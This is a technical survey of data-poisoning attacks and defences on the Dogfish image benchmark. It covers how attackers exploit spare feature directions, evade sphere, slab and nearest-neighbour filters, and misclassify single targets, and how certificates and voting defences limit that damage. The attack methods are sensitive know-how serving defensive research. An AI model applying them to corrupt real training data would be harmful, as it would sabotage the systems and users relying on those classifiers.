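All these certificates assume that the defender's training method is known. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* drops that assumption and looks for the fewest label changes that would let some linear classifier fit the whole relabeled training set and get the chosen test image wrong. Finding this number is NP-complete, whereas a quick sort is enough for least squares. The original Dogfish has 2,048 features and only 1,801 images to fit, including the test image, so some linear classifier almost certainly gets every clean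 training label right and the test image wrong. Every prediction would then have a robustness of zero flips by this measure, although real training methods would rarely choose such a classifier.

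## What attacks on Dogfish show about defences

The original Dogfish has more features (2,048) than training images (1,800), so a linear classifier can fit almost any point an attacker adds, whatever its label, and still classify every clean training image correctly. This explains most of the attack results on Dogfish and makes them hard to interpret as tests of a defence.

### The spare directions

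Two photographs with three features each would be two points in three-dimensional space, and a plane can pass through both of them and the origin. If training changes the classifier's weights in the direction perpendicular to that plane, the scores of both photographs stay the same. The score of a third point off the plane changes, so training can give that point any label.

On Dogfish, the 1,800 photographs span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 248 directions perpendicular to all of them. Let p be an added image and u the part of its features h(p) that lies in those spare directions. Changing the weights from w to w + cu leaves every clean training score as it was, and changes the score of p by

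c(u·h(p)) = c|u|².

Some value of c gives p whatever label the attacker attached to it. This also changes the score of a test image t by c(u·h(t)), in proportion to the component of h(t) along u.

The shorter u is, the more the weights have to change to fit the poison, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages big changes. Poison that resembles ordinary photographs is therefore harder to fit than poison that differs greatly from them.

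An attacker who adds more than 248 different points runs out of spare directions. This is not a sharp limit, because the classifier only has to put each point on the correct side of the boundary, and some attacks place all their poison at a few locations. MNIST 1–7, by contrast, has far more training images (13,007) than pixels per image (784). Koh and colleagues note this difference and warn that attackers on Dogfish may be able to exploit overfitting.

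### Two filters and a worst case

Steinhardt and colleagues protected a linear SVM on Dogfish with two outlier filters. The sphere filter keeps a point with features z and label y only if it is close enough to the centre μ of its labelled class:

|z − μ| ≤ r.

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. With μ′ as the centre of the other class, it keeps the point if

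|(z − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s.

The sphere stops an attacker from placing poison very far away in any direction. The slab is narrower in the one direction that matters most for telling dogs from fish. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest, for example, strict limits r and s that make the filters discard 30% of the data.

They then put a ceiling on the damage from any poison that gets past both filters. For every choice of weights w,

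worst-case loss ≤ average loss of w on the clean data + ε × largest loss of w on any permitted point,

where ε is the poisoning budget as a share of the clean data. The bound on undefended classifiers discussed earlier has the same form, with the clean classifier as w. Here an algorithm searches for the w that makes the ceiling lowest. It repeatedly finds the permitted point with the greatest loss and then adjusts the weights to reduce the right-hand side. The lowest value it reaches is the certificate, and the points it finds on the way form an attack. Because the loss is convex, the loss from this attack and the certificate draw together as the number of steps grows.

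On Dogfish, the upper bound on the worst-case loss nearly matched the loss that the attack achieved. Even with 540 poison points, a budget of 30%, the worst-case loss stayed below 0.1. A misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier can get at most 10% of the clean training images wrong. None of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4%.

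The step from training images to new ones is the weak point on so small a dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues justify it with a standard result, which limits the gap between the average loss on n training images and the expected loss on new ones to

ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)).

Here ρ is the largest permitted length of the weight vector, R is the largest length of an image's features, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. For 1,800 images and a δ of 5%, the bracket is 0.076. The product ρR is the highest score any image could get, and it must be at least 1, since the hinge loss reaches zero only at a score of 1. If ρR is 1, the guaranteed loss on new images rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. If ρR is 5, the guarantee is 0.48, which would allow almost half the images to be misclassified.

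The real gap is probably much smaller, because the formula covers every possible classifier at once. But an attacker who knows the test images can try to widen it, as in the attacks on Dogfish in the 2023 comparison of seven tasks. The attack that comes with the certificate is designed to raise training loss, not to widen this gap.

Steinhardt and colleagues present the certificate as a tool for judging defences at the design stage, because computing it requires clean data that a deployed system would not have.

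### When poison moves the filter

The 4% and 10% figures depend on a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which no real filter has. When Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the test with the same 30% budget but estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the error on Dogfish rose from 1% to 22%.

The attacker's budget strongly affects how far from the true class centre poison can sit without being removed. Suppose the attacker labels all 540 poison points "dog" and puts them in one place. They make up 37.5% of the 1,440 points now labelled "dog", so the estimated centre moves 37.5% of the way towards them. A sphere of fixed radius r around the new centre then admits poison up to 1.6r from the true centre. With 54 points, a 3% budget, the centre moves less than 6% of the way and the limit is about 1.06r.

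The slab is a bigger problem than the sphere. Moving the centres also rotates the line between them, and the slab rotates with it. In the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate on MNIST 1–7, the rotated slab admits poison far on the wrong side of the other class. They could still certify both image datasets as resilient when the budget was 5% or less.

According to the paper's abstract, Dogfish is resilient to attack "even under a simple defense". This holds if the filter has perfect knowledge or the attacker has a small budget. The 22% result, which appears later in the paper, is for a deployable filter against an attacker with a large budget. That figure comes from a single attack, so the worst case could be higher.

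### Getting past five filters

Koh and colleagues kept the budget at 3% or less and tested the attack against five filters. Each filter estimates what is normal from the poisoned data and discards the most unusual 5% of each class. Two are the sphere and the slab. A third trains a classifier on all the data and discards the points it fits worst. The fourth discards points that lie outside the main directions in which the data vary, and the fifth discards points far from their five nearest neighbours.

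The attack has to beat each filter without knowing which one the defender will use. It therefore places poison only where the sphere and slab filters allow, and it clusters the poison points tightly. A point with many near-identical neighbours is not an outlier to a nearest-neighbour filter, however unusual its location. A classifier is also more likely to fit a cluster of points than a single one, which helps the attack get past the loss-based filter.

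Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any larger set of poison. The proof assumes that the region where poison is permitted is convex and stays fixed, and it allows fractional copies of a point. At a 3% budget on Dogfish, the attack uses 27 copies of each of two points. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because an attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

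On Dogfish, 18 poison points (1% of the training data) raised the error from 1% to 5%, and 54 points raised it to 8%. On the Enron spam data, the same attack raised the error from 3% to 13% and then to more than 20%. Like Dogfish, Enron has about as many features as training examples, so overfitting alone can't explain the difference. The room for poison and the separation of the classes, discussed earlier, probably matter more.

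Of the defences added to the sphere, the slab limited the attack most. With 1% poison, the attacker could raise the error on Dogfish to 8% if the poison did not have to get past the slab, and to 5% if it did. The nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on directions of variation added almost no protection.

The 8% figure probably understates what an attacker could do. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks but ran only one on Dogfish. That attack was the weakest of the three in a direct comparison on Enron, where it caused an error of 18.3%, compared with 22.5% and 23.7% for the others. They left Dogfish out of the other tests because it had seemed harder to attack. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it means that a dataset that seems resilient at first gets weaker tests later.

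### A smaller budget that does more damage

The two papers appear to contradict each other. Steinhardt and colleagues report at most 4% error with 540 poison points, while Koh and colleagues report 8% with only 54.

The filters explain part of the difference. The later ones estimate their centres from poisoned data, though 54 poisoned points can't move the centres far. The later filters also discard only 5% of the data, so they are looser if the earlier limits did exclude 30%. The attacks have different goals as well, since the earlier one raises the training loss while the later one directly raises the loss on the 600 test images. Koh and colleagues also chose the later attack's step size by how well it worked on those images. Targeting the test images could make a large difference because there are more features than photographs. No published run changes only one of these things at a time.

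Koh and colleagues tested whether their attacks on Enron relied on overfitting. If the attacks did, a heavier penalty on large weights should have weakened them, but the error generally rose. A heavier penalty makes the classifier less able to fit both the poison and the clean emails, so it fits some of the clean ones worse. Koh and colleagues did not repeat the test on Dogfish, where it would have been more informative. The Enron result also differs from the results for flipped labels, where a heavier penalty seemed to make predictions safer, so advice about penalties does not carry over from one kind of attack to another.

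The hinge loss may be part of the problem. Koh and colleagues point out that if a learner could directly minimise its number of mistakes, an attacker who controls a share ε of the training data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the training error. With 54 poisoned points out of 1,854, that limit is 3 percentage points, but the error on Dogfish's test images rose by more than twice that. Either the hinge loss lets a few distant points outweigh many ordinary ones, or the attack exploited differences between the training and test images.

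### Attacks aimed at a chosen classifier

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) splits the attacker's problem in two. The attacker first picks a bad classifier, for example one that gets 20% of the test images wrong, and then chooses poison that makes training produce it. The attack adds poison one point at a time, each time choosing the point on which the current classifier does worst compared with the chosen one. If the loss is convex and training includes a suitable penalty, the trained classifier provably approaches the chosen one as the number of points grows.

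The method also gives a minimum number of poison points. Training will not produce the chosen classifier if some rival has a lower total loss. Leaving out the penalty terms, the number of poison points must be at least

(clean loss of the chosen classifier − clean loss of the rival) ÷ (most that one point can favour the chosen classifier over the rival),

where both clean losses are totals over the training set. The best rival gives the highest minimum.

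On Dogfish, 32 poisoning points cut an SVM's accuracy from 98.5% to 89.8%, 89 points cut it to 82.0%, and 169 cut it to 71.7%. Any attack would need at least 15, 45 and 83 points, respectively, to reach the same classifiers, so a better attack could reduce the number of points by about half at most. These minimums apply only to those particular classifiers, and reaching a different classifier with the same error might take fewer points.

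These experiments used no defence, so they are useful as a baseline. Reducing accuracy to about 90% took a poisoning budget of 1.8% on Dogfish and 42% on MNIST 1–7. Steinhardt and colleagues had described both datasets as resilient behind an ideal filter, but without a filter Dogfish is much easier to attack than MNIST 1–7.

Suya and colleagues also show that testing with a single attack can mislead. Their attack and one from Koh and colleagues did about equally well against the SVM. Against logistic regression, with 181 poison points, their attack cut accuracy to 72.5%, while under the older attack accuracy rose to 99.5%, a point above the clean accuracy. The older attack failed because changing the loss function had made its optimisation problem too hard to solve well. A tester who had only that attack would have wrongly concluded that logistic regression on Dogfish was immune to a 10%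 budget.

| Filter | Poison points added | Dogfish test error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and slab, true centres | 540 (30%) | At most 4% in attacks | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| Sphere and slab, estimated centres | 540 (30%) | 22% | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| Each of five filters in turn | 18 (1%) | 5% | Koh and colleagues |
| Each of five filters in turn | 54 (3%) | 8% | Koh and colleagues |
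| None | 32 (1.8%) | 10.2% | Suya and colleagues |
| None | 89 (4.9%) | 18.0% | Suya and colleagues |
| None | 169 (9.4%) | 28.3% | Suya and colleagues |

The measured benefit of the filters depends almost entirely on which attack supplies the undefended baseline. On the way to their second classifier, Suya and colleagues record an error of 11.3% at about 53 poisoning points without filters, compared with 8% for 54 points with filters, a difference of about 3 percentage points. But an attack in the 2023 comparison reached a test error of 31.8% with the same budget and no filter, which raises the difference to about 24 percentage points. A fair test therefore needs the strongest available attack both with and without the filters.

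### One photograph at a time

An attacker who wants only one wrong prediction has a much easier job. Koh and Liang took the 591 test images that their classifier got right and attacked each separately. They changed the prediction for 335 of these test images (57%) by altering just one of the 1,800 training images in each attack. Altering two training images was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

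Their explanation matches the geometry above. The attack moves a training image's features in a direction in which the other photographs hardly vary, so few of them counteract the change. The classifier overfits in that direction and misclassifies the chosen test image.

Shafahi and colleagues succeeded on all 1,099 of their test images, each time by adding a single photograph to the training set. The classifier's median confidence in the wrong labels was 99.6%. They attribute the perfect success rate to the model having more weights than training examples, and caution against expecting it on other tasks with a frozen extractor.

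The classifier's ability to fit the poison only partly explains this, because it must also misclassify the chosen test image, which is not in the training data. The poison's features nearly match those of the test image, so u·h(t) is close to |u|², and the weight change that makes the classifier fit the poison's label shifts the test image's score towards that label by about the same amount. Most other test images have features with only a small component along u, which is consistent with the tiny drop in overall accuracy.

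Most of the apparent robustness of the other 43% of predictions disappeared under the later attack, so the 57% is not evidence that they were safe from a single poisoned image. The classifier was of the same kind, and neither experiment used a defence. The later attack did have some advantages, since it added a photograph instead of altering one, and in one version it could change each colour value by up to two steps out of 255, where Koh and Liang allowed half a step.

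Shafahi and colleagues also added cats as a third class, which brought the training set to 2,700 images, and succeeded on all 100 test images they tried. They argue that there are still more weights than examples, since three classes have 6,144 weights. But fixing the scores of 2,701 images exactly means fixing two differences between class scores per image, or 5,402 conditions, and only 4,096 combinations of weights affect those differences. The attack still worked, which suggests that it does not need more weights than conditions, and that adding a few hundred photographs to Dogfish would not stop it.

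*MetaPoison* reports a smaller test on Dogfish with a different extractor, a six-layer network. One poisoned dog image was enough to change the prediction for each of the first ten fish, and validation accuracy was 82% before and after. At that accuracy, one or two of the ten fish could have been misclassified before the attack, and the description does not mention excluding such cases. The result shows that success does not depend on Inception v3, but ten images add little to the evidence from the 1,099.

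### Training the whole network

Single-image attacks look much weaker when the victim trains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network already trained on the task. One poisoned frog could not make the network classify an airplane as a frog, because the lower layers adjusted and moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs. A reliable effect required about 50 poisoned images made from different photographs, each with a faint copy of the chosen test image blended in. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the test image was a bird and the poisons were dogs.

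They conclude that the two kinds of training react to poison in fundamentally different ways. Their measurements of the features support this, but the experiments also differ in the ratio of training images to features, which could matter too. The CIFAR-10 network has fewer than 200 features in its last layer and 50,000 training images, so even a frozen version would have much less freedom to fit a single odd point. Training the same network on the same data with its lower layers frozen would show how much protection comes from this ratio and how much from retraining those layers.

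Some of the apparent protection was due to a weakness in the earlier attack. *MetaPoison* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment but chose the poison by simulating a few steps of the victim's training. About 25 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate, without the blended copies. The attack also succeeded 40% to 90% of the time on networks trained from scratch when 1% of the training images were poisoned. The older feature-matching method never succeeded on these networks, because the attacker has no finished feature extractor to match features on.

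A defender could therefore test the older attack on a network trained from scratch, see no successes at any budget, and wrongly conclude that retraining is a defence. Dogfish in its usual form can't show whether retraining works as a defence, because its feature extractor never changes.

### Poison that is not a photograph

The attacks on whole test sets, by Steinhardt, Koh, Suya and their colleagues, add lists of 2,048 numbers as poison. Koh and Liang, Shafahi and colleagues, and *MetaPoison* attack single images by changing the pixels of photographs, so their poison is always an image.

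Some of those lists could not come from any photograph, because Inception v3 computes each feature by averaging values that are never negative. Koh and colleagues let the poison's features on Dogfish take any value, including negative ones, but restrict spam emails to whole, non-negative word counts and digits to the normal range of pixel values. Dogfish has the loosest rule of the four datasets they use for two-class tests. Requiring non-negative features would be an easy improvement, and the method of Steinhardt and colleagues can handle such extra constraints.

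Letting the attacker place poison anywhere in feature space does not weaken a certificate, but it makes a successful attack harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues raise the error to 8%, which refutes the claim that these filters alone guarantee safety. They do not show that someone who uploads photographs could do the same, and a defender who computes all the features from submitted images might never face such poison.

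Shafahi and colleagues made their poison from real images, so their results support a more practical claim, that last-layer training on Dogfish is not safe from someone who can contribute one photograph. A failed attack of this kind is only weak evidence of safety, as the 57% figure showed, because searching through possible images is difficult and a better search may succeed.

None of these single-image results involved an outlier filter, but one would probably help. Koh and Liang suggested that a defender might detect their altered images by examining the features, which change far more than the pixels. The poison from Shafahi and colleagues should be even easier to catch, because it is labelled "dog" but has almost the features of a fish. On Dogfish, the average fish is about five standard deviations from the average dog along the direction the classifier uses, so a slab filter that discards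 the most extreme 5% of dogs ought to remove most such poison.

The other filters might do worse. The poison sits among real fish, so a nearest-neighbour filter that ignores labels would not flag it. A filter that discards badly fitted points would probably miss it too, since the classifier that Shafahi and colleagues trained fits every example almost perfectly. A nearest-neighbour filter that compares labels should flag an image labelled dog among images labelled fish, but even that filter may miss the poison from *MetaPoison*. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the poisoned images were not near the chosen test image or among the images of its class.

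A proper test would run each filter against the existing poison and then let the attacker adapt to it, as Koh and colleagues did for attacks on whole test sets. To get past the slab filter, the attacker would have to keep the poison closer to the dogs, where it has less in common with the chosen fish. Adding more poisoned photographs might make up for this, and the number needed would measure the filter better than its success against an attack that wasn't designed to evade filters.

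## What 1,800 training images and 600 test images can resolve

Dogfish's 600 test images are enough to distinguish a working defence from no defence, but seldom enough to rank two good ones. Each image accounts for 0.17 percentage points of accuracy. After 25 label flips, the certified classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues still classifies at least 485 images correctly, while the undefended one classifies at most 3 correctly. Sampling error could not explain that gap, but differences of a few percentage points are much harder to interpret.

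### From percentages to images

The certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips means 488 correct images out of 600. The certificate for each image is a proof, so the only uncertainty is how often it would succeed on other photographs of dogs and fish. If the test images are a random sample of such photographs, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n the number of test images. This gives 81.3% ± 3.1 points. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of n, an interval of ±1 point would take about 5,800 test images.

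The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval works better. For a clean error of 1.3%, or 8 of the 600 test images, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%, so the true error could be about half or twice the measured one.

The number of flips needed to reach a given accuracy is also uncertain. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that pushing their certified accuracy below 50% would take more than four times as many flips as the 23 that defeat the undefended classifier. Their certified accuracy crosses 50% at about 104 flips, where it falls by roughly 0.4 points per flip. Its interval is ±4 points, so the crossing point is uncertain by about ten flips either way. The low end, 94 flips, is barely above 92, which is four times 23.

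A larger test set would be easy to build for the held-out version, because the contest's fish classes have at least 11,712 training images and the held-out extractor was trained on none of them. The original version can't use these images as freely because of feature leakage.

### Two defences on the same images

Suppose two settings of a defence score 80.8% and 79.7%, or 485 and 478 of the 600 test images. If each had its own test set, the difference would be 1.2 ± 4.5 points, too uncertain to show which setting is better. But both settings classify the same images, and they get most of them either both right or both wrong. Only the images that one setting classifies correctly and the other doesn't help to rank them.

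If the two settings were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability p, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. All four rows below are consistent with the same two scores.

| Only the first setting correct | Only the second correct | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 images | 0 images | 0.016 |
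| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 33 | 0.48 |

The same seven-image lead can thus be fairly good evidence or almost none, and readers can't tell which from the two percentages. Papers should publish each test image's file name, its prediction and the largest number of changes certified. Anyone could then compare two defences at any poisoning budget. They should choose the budget before looking at the results, since a search through many budgets will often turn up a small p-value by chance.

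The test also sets a minimum size for a significant difference. Six disagreements that all favour one side give a p-value of 0.031, and five give 0.063. Six images are one percentage point of Dogfish's 600-image test set, so a smaller difference can never reach the usual 5% level.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval from the test set describes only one trained classifier. Another 1,800 training photographs would have produced a different classifier with different weaknesses. A tester can reshuffle the 2,400 images into new training and test sets and repeat the experiment, but because these sets overlap, the results will vary less than they would with new photographs.

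The feature extractor also varies between pretraining runs, because each run starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. Suya and colleagues give no error bars for their attacks because, they say, different random seeds produce almost identical results with linear models. This is reasonable when only the last layer is trained, but it does not account for variation from a new extractor or new training images.

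The choice of classes probably matters most. Even among the three pairs of handwritten digits that Suya and colleagues attacked, the same poisoning budget did almost three times as much damage to one pair as to another. However, the pairs were not a random sample, because they chose two of them to represent harder and easier targets.

The benefit of a defence also varies by task. Suya and colleagues tested the sphere and slab filters on three tasks. The filters removed about 87% of the damage on ones and sevens, about half on Dogfish and only 20% on the Enron emails. The poisoning budget was 10% for the digits and 3% for the other two. Testing on only one task would have made the filters look excellent, fair or poor, depending on the task.

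### How many pairs of classes?

Testing a defence on more Dogfish images cannot show how it performs on other classes. A tester needs many pairs of classes for that. Suppose the benefit of a defence varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, an assumed figure because nobody seems to have measured it for image classes. The 95% interval for the average benefit would then be roughly as follows.

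| Pairs of classes | Interval for the average benefit |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±6.2 points |
| 10 | ±3.6 points |
| 20 | ±2.3 points |
| 50 | ±1.4 points |
| 100 | ±1.0 point |

Counting the class pairs on which a defence helps avoids the assumption. If it helps on all of 20 randomly chosen pairs, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it helps on at least 86% of such pairs. If it helps on a single randomly chosen pair, the tester can conclude only that it helps on at least 5%. A success on Dogfish doesn't support even that conclusion, because dogs and fish were not chosen at random.

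Twenty pairs seem a sensible minimum for a claim about defences in general, at least for photographs like ImageNet's. The experiment could be surprisingly cheap:

1. Draw 40 ImageNet classes at random and form 20 pairs that share no class. More than 800 of the 1,000 contest classes have at least 1,200 training images, enough for 900 training and 300 test images each.
2. Delete all 40 classes and their close relatives from the pretraining data, so that one extractor can serve every pair. Train three extractors from different starting weights.
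3. For each pair and extractor, draw five different training and test sets. Run the strongest available attack with the defence on and off, adapting the attack to each case.
4. Average the 15 results for each pair, then calculate the interval from the 20 averages.

This requires 300 comparisons but only three pretraining runs, and the linear classifiers train quickly. The averaging in the last step is essential because, if the benefit varies mainly between pairs, treating all 300 results as independent would make the interval almost four times too narrow. Three extractors are too few to measure the variation between pretraining runs precisely, but enough to reveal a large effect.

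### Poison fitted to the test images

All these intervals assume that nobody used the test images to design the poison, but researchers often give the attacker those images. Koh and colleagues defend this by pointing out that some attackers choose the test set themselves. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one website knows which pages to target.

That argument applies to an attack on particular predictions. An indiscriminate attacker wants to cause errors on future images, and the 600 test images only stand in for those. If the poison exploits peculiarities of the 600, the test error overstates the damage.

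The exaggeration may be very large on Dogfish. The gap that Suya and colleagues found between training and test error at a 3% budget also appears at much smaller budgets. These errors are for the best attack at each budget.

| Poisoning budget | Poison points, approximately | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 9 | 2.6% | 17.8% |
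| 1% | 18 | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 36 | 5.3% | 27.3% |
| 3% | 54 | 6.5% | 31.8% |

Roughly two poison points add about 52 errors among the 600 test images but only about 13 among the 1,800 training images. Suya and colleagues blame this on the small number of images and large number of features. They did not see the same problem on Enron or the handwritten ones and sevens.

The error on new photographs is probably between the training error and the test error. The training error is too low because the classifier was fitted to the training images, and the test error is too high because the attacker targeted the test images. At a 3% budget, the two differ by 25 points. The usual confidence interval for the test error is only ±3.7 points, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

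Choosing among attacks adds to the problem. For the attacks that aim at a chosen bad classifier, Suya and colleagues tried target classifiers with error rates from 5% to 70% and kept whichever led to the most damage. A defender who tries ten noise levels on the test set and reports the best one makes the same mistake, but understates the damage instead of overstating it.

Giving the attacker a separate set of images and measuring the damage on images not used in the attack would be a better remedy than the caution Suya and colleagues urge. This would also match their own definition of the attacker's goal, which refers to fresh test data.

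Without new photographs, a tester can split the 600 test images in half, design the poison with one half and measure the error on the other, then swap the halves. Each image is then used once to test a poison that was designed without it. New photographs would be better, because splitting leaves the attacker only 300 images to work with each time. The tester should also report the error on the attacker's images, because the gap between the two errors shows how far the poison was fitted to those images.

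Single-image attacks do not need this remedy because they assume the attacker knows the target image. Certificates for individual predictions also avoid this problem because they cover every attack within the budget, including one designed using the test images.

### Defences that divide up the data

A small training set also limits which defences a tester can try. The voting method of Levine and Feizi, with one classifier for each of k parts of the training data, also works against added or deleted images, each of which can change only one vote. For two classes, the vote certifies

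⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − t)/2⌋ changes,

where t is 1 if a tied vote would go to the loser and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most k/2 changes.

Certifying 100 label flips on Dogfish would therefore take about 200 classifiers with nine training images each, and they would all have to agree. If a tenth of them voted the other way, the certificate would fall to 80 flips. Certifying 100 flips at that level of agreement would take 250 classifiers with about seven images each.

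Altered photographs are harder to certify against than flipped labels. Replacing a photograph counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. A label flip counts as one only because Levine and Feizi use a special version of their method for that attack, which assigns images to parts without using the labels. Certifying against 100 replacements would need about 400 classifiers, each trained on four or five images on average. The general method assigns images by a formula based on their pixels, so the parts vary in size and mix of classes. If the formula acts like a random draw, about 80 of the 400 parts would contain no dogs or no fish.

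Small poisoning budgets are much easier to certify against. If three classifiers trained on 600 images each vote unanimously, their prediction is certified against any one added photograph, the budget Shafahi and colleagues used in their single-image attack. Five classifiers trained on 360 images each would do the same for one altered photograph. Nobody seems to have published this test on Dogfish, although it would take very little computing.

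How far one can divide the data depends on how much each classifier needs. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest a rule of thumb:

largest useful k ≈ training images ÷ images one classifier needs for good accuracy.

If a Dogfish classifier needs 90 images, k should be at most about 20, which limits the certificate to ten changes. A tester can find out how many images a classifier needs by training on random samples of 10, 30 and 90 images before building any ensemble. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that voting over parts comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

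Classifiers trained on very few images do much better with good features. Levine and Feizi split the CIFAR-10 training set into 1,000 parts of 50 images and trained a whole network on each. A typical network got 23.2% of the test images right, and the networks' combined vote got 44.5%. With frozen features learned from the unlabelled images, the figures were 75.8% and 89.0%. Each part had about five images per class. Splitting Dogfish's 1,800 training images among 200 classifiers would give each one nine images, or about the same number per class, so using 200 classifiers is plausible if the features are good enough.

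However, those features came from 50,000 unlabelled images, and Dogfish's 1,800 are too few to learn them from. The tester has to use features pretrained on other data, and must again decide whether that data may include dogs and fish.

### Ways around the limit

Letting the classifiers' training sets overlap helps only a little. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several classifiers. This raised the share of certified predictions by up to 3.87 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Each classifier still trains on about 1/k of the data, and a unanimous vote still certifies no more than k/2 changes.

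Classifiers can also train on unlabelled examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) usually splits the data into 80 parts and uses co-training and self-training, in which classifiers supply the missing labels. This can make the classifiers more accurate, but the number of parts still sets the maximum robustness. In a label-flipping test on Dogfish, each classifier could use all 1,800 photographs this way.

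Mohgaonkar and colleagues exceed the older rule's k/2 limit for label flips. That rule assumes that one flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. A tester who can prove how many flips each classifier withstands can add these numbers to certify more flips. Suppose nine Dogfish classifiers, trained on 200 images each, vote unanimously, and changing any one vote takes 25 flips. An attacker must change five votes, which takes 125 flips, so the prediction is safe against 124. The older rule would certify four. On MNIST, the new method certified a median of 356 flips with 12 parts, against 82 with 1,200 parts. Certifying 100 flips therefore requires 200 classifiers only under the older rule.

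A defence can also avoid dividing the data. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies classifiers that have only a few training images per class, even if the attacker replaces both images and labels. For each class, the method measures the distance in feature space from the test image to every training image, discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the smallest average. As long as the attacker controls no more images per class than the method discards at each end, the clean images limit how far the poison can shift this average.

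With 900 images per class, the method could in principle tolerate up to 449 poisoned images in each. The number it could certify for a given photograph would depend on how much closer the photograph is to its own class than to the other. Wang, Zou and Jia used features from CLIP and DINOv2, two networks pretrained on very large image collections that almost certainly include dogs and fish. Running the method on held-out features would show how much of its robustness remains without pretraining on those animals.

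## Wider benchmarks and threats outside the Dogfish design

Early tests of single-image attacks on CIFAR-10 often used just one pair of classes, such as frogs and airplanes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) found that an attack's success depended heavily on the pair, and introduced a benchmark that chooses pairs at random. It covers single-image attacks and backdoor attacks triggered by a small patch on the test image. The benchmark scores attacks and includes no defences, but it tests much that Dogfish leaves out.

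### Four tasks with the same rules

In each trial, the researchers pick a test image and a wrong class at random. The attacker alters some of the wrong class's training images, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 and leaving the labels unchanged. The attack succeeds if the trained network puts the test image in the wrong class. The researchers test every attack on the same random draws, 100 for most tasks and 25 for the slowest.

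| Task | Pretraining data | Data open to the attacker | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | CIFAR-100 | 250 images from each of 10 classes | 25 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | None | All 50,000 images | 500 (1%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, last layer only | First 100 classes | The other 100 classes | 250 (0.5%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | None | All 200 classes | 250 (0.25%) |

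Tiny ImageNet has 500 small training images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. In the two last-layer tasks, the attacker designs the poison on one network, and the researchers test it on that network and on two others that the attacker has not seen.

### Separating classes without deleting any

Rosenfeld and colleagues kept dogs and fish out of pretraining by deleting them from ImageNet. The unified benchmark gets a similar separation without deleting anything, because CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share no classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the extractor learns from half of the classes and the attacker works on the other half. A single extractor can therefore work for many pairs of target classes, whereas the held-out Dogfish extractor suits only dogs and fish.

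The separation is looser, though. CIFAR-100 includes wolves and pickup trucks, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks, and splitting a class list in half doesn't ensure that related classes land in the same half. The extractors are also weaker. Those for Tiny ImageNet are trained on 50,000 small images and correctly classify only 62% to 67% of test images from their own pretraining classes, while the held-out ResNet-50 was trained on more than a million larger images. Weaker features often make poisoning easier, so the same attacks might do worse against a better extractor.

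Earlier experiments had often pretrained and attacked a network on the same images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead, the success rate of feature collision, the attack Shafahi and colleagues used on Dogfish, fell from 92% to 16%, and that of hidden-trigger backdoors fell from 69% to 25%. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable than the original tests implied.

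But both of those comparisons also replaced a small, older network with a ResNet-18. That replacement alone cut the success of hidden-trigger backdoors to 18%. The convex polytope attack surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poisoned images. It already used a ResNet-18, and its success rose from 88% to 100%. This comparison is the least confounded of the three, and it agrees with the truck-and-ship experiments, in which removing the target classes from pretraining seemed to make poisoning more damaging.

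### How far the earlier attacks fell

The first column of results below comes from the researchers' reconstruction of each attack's original test. The others come from the benchmark.

| Attack | Original conditions | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, last layer, known network | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
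| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0% |
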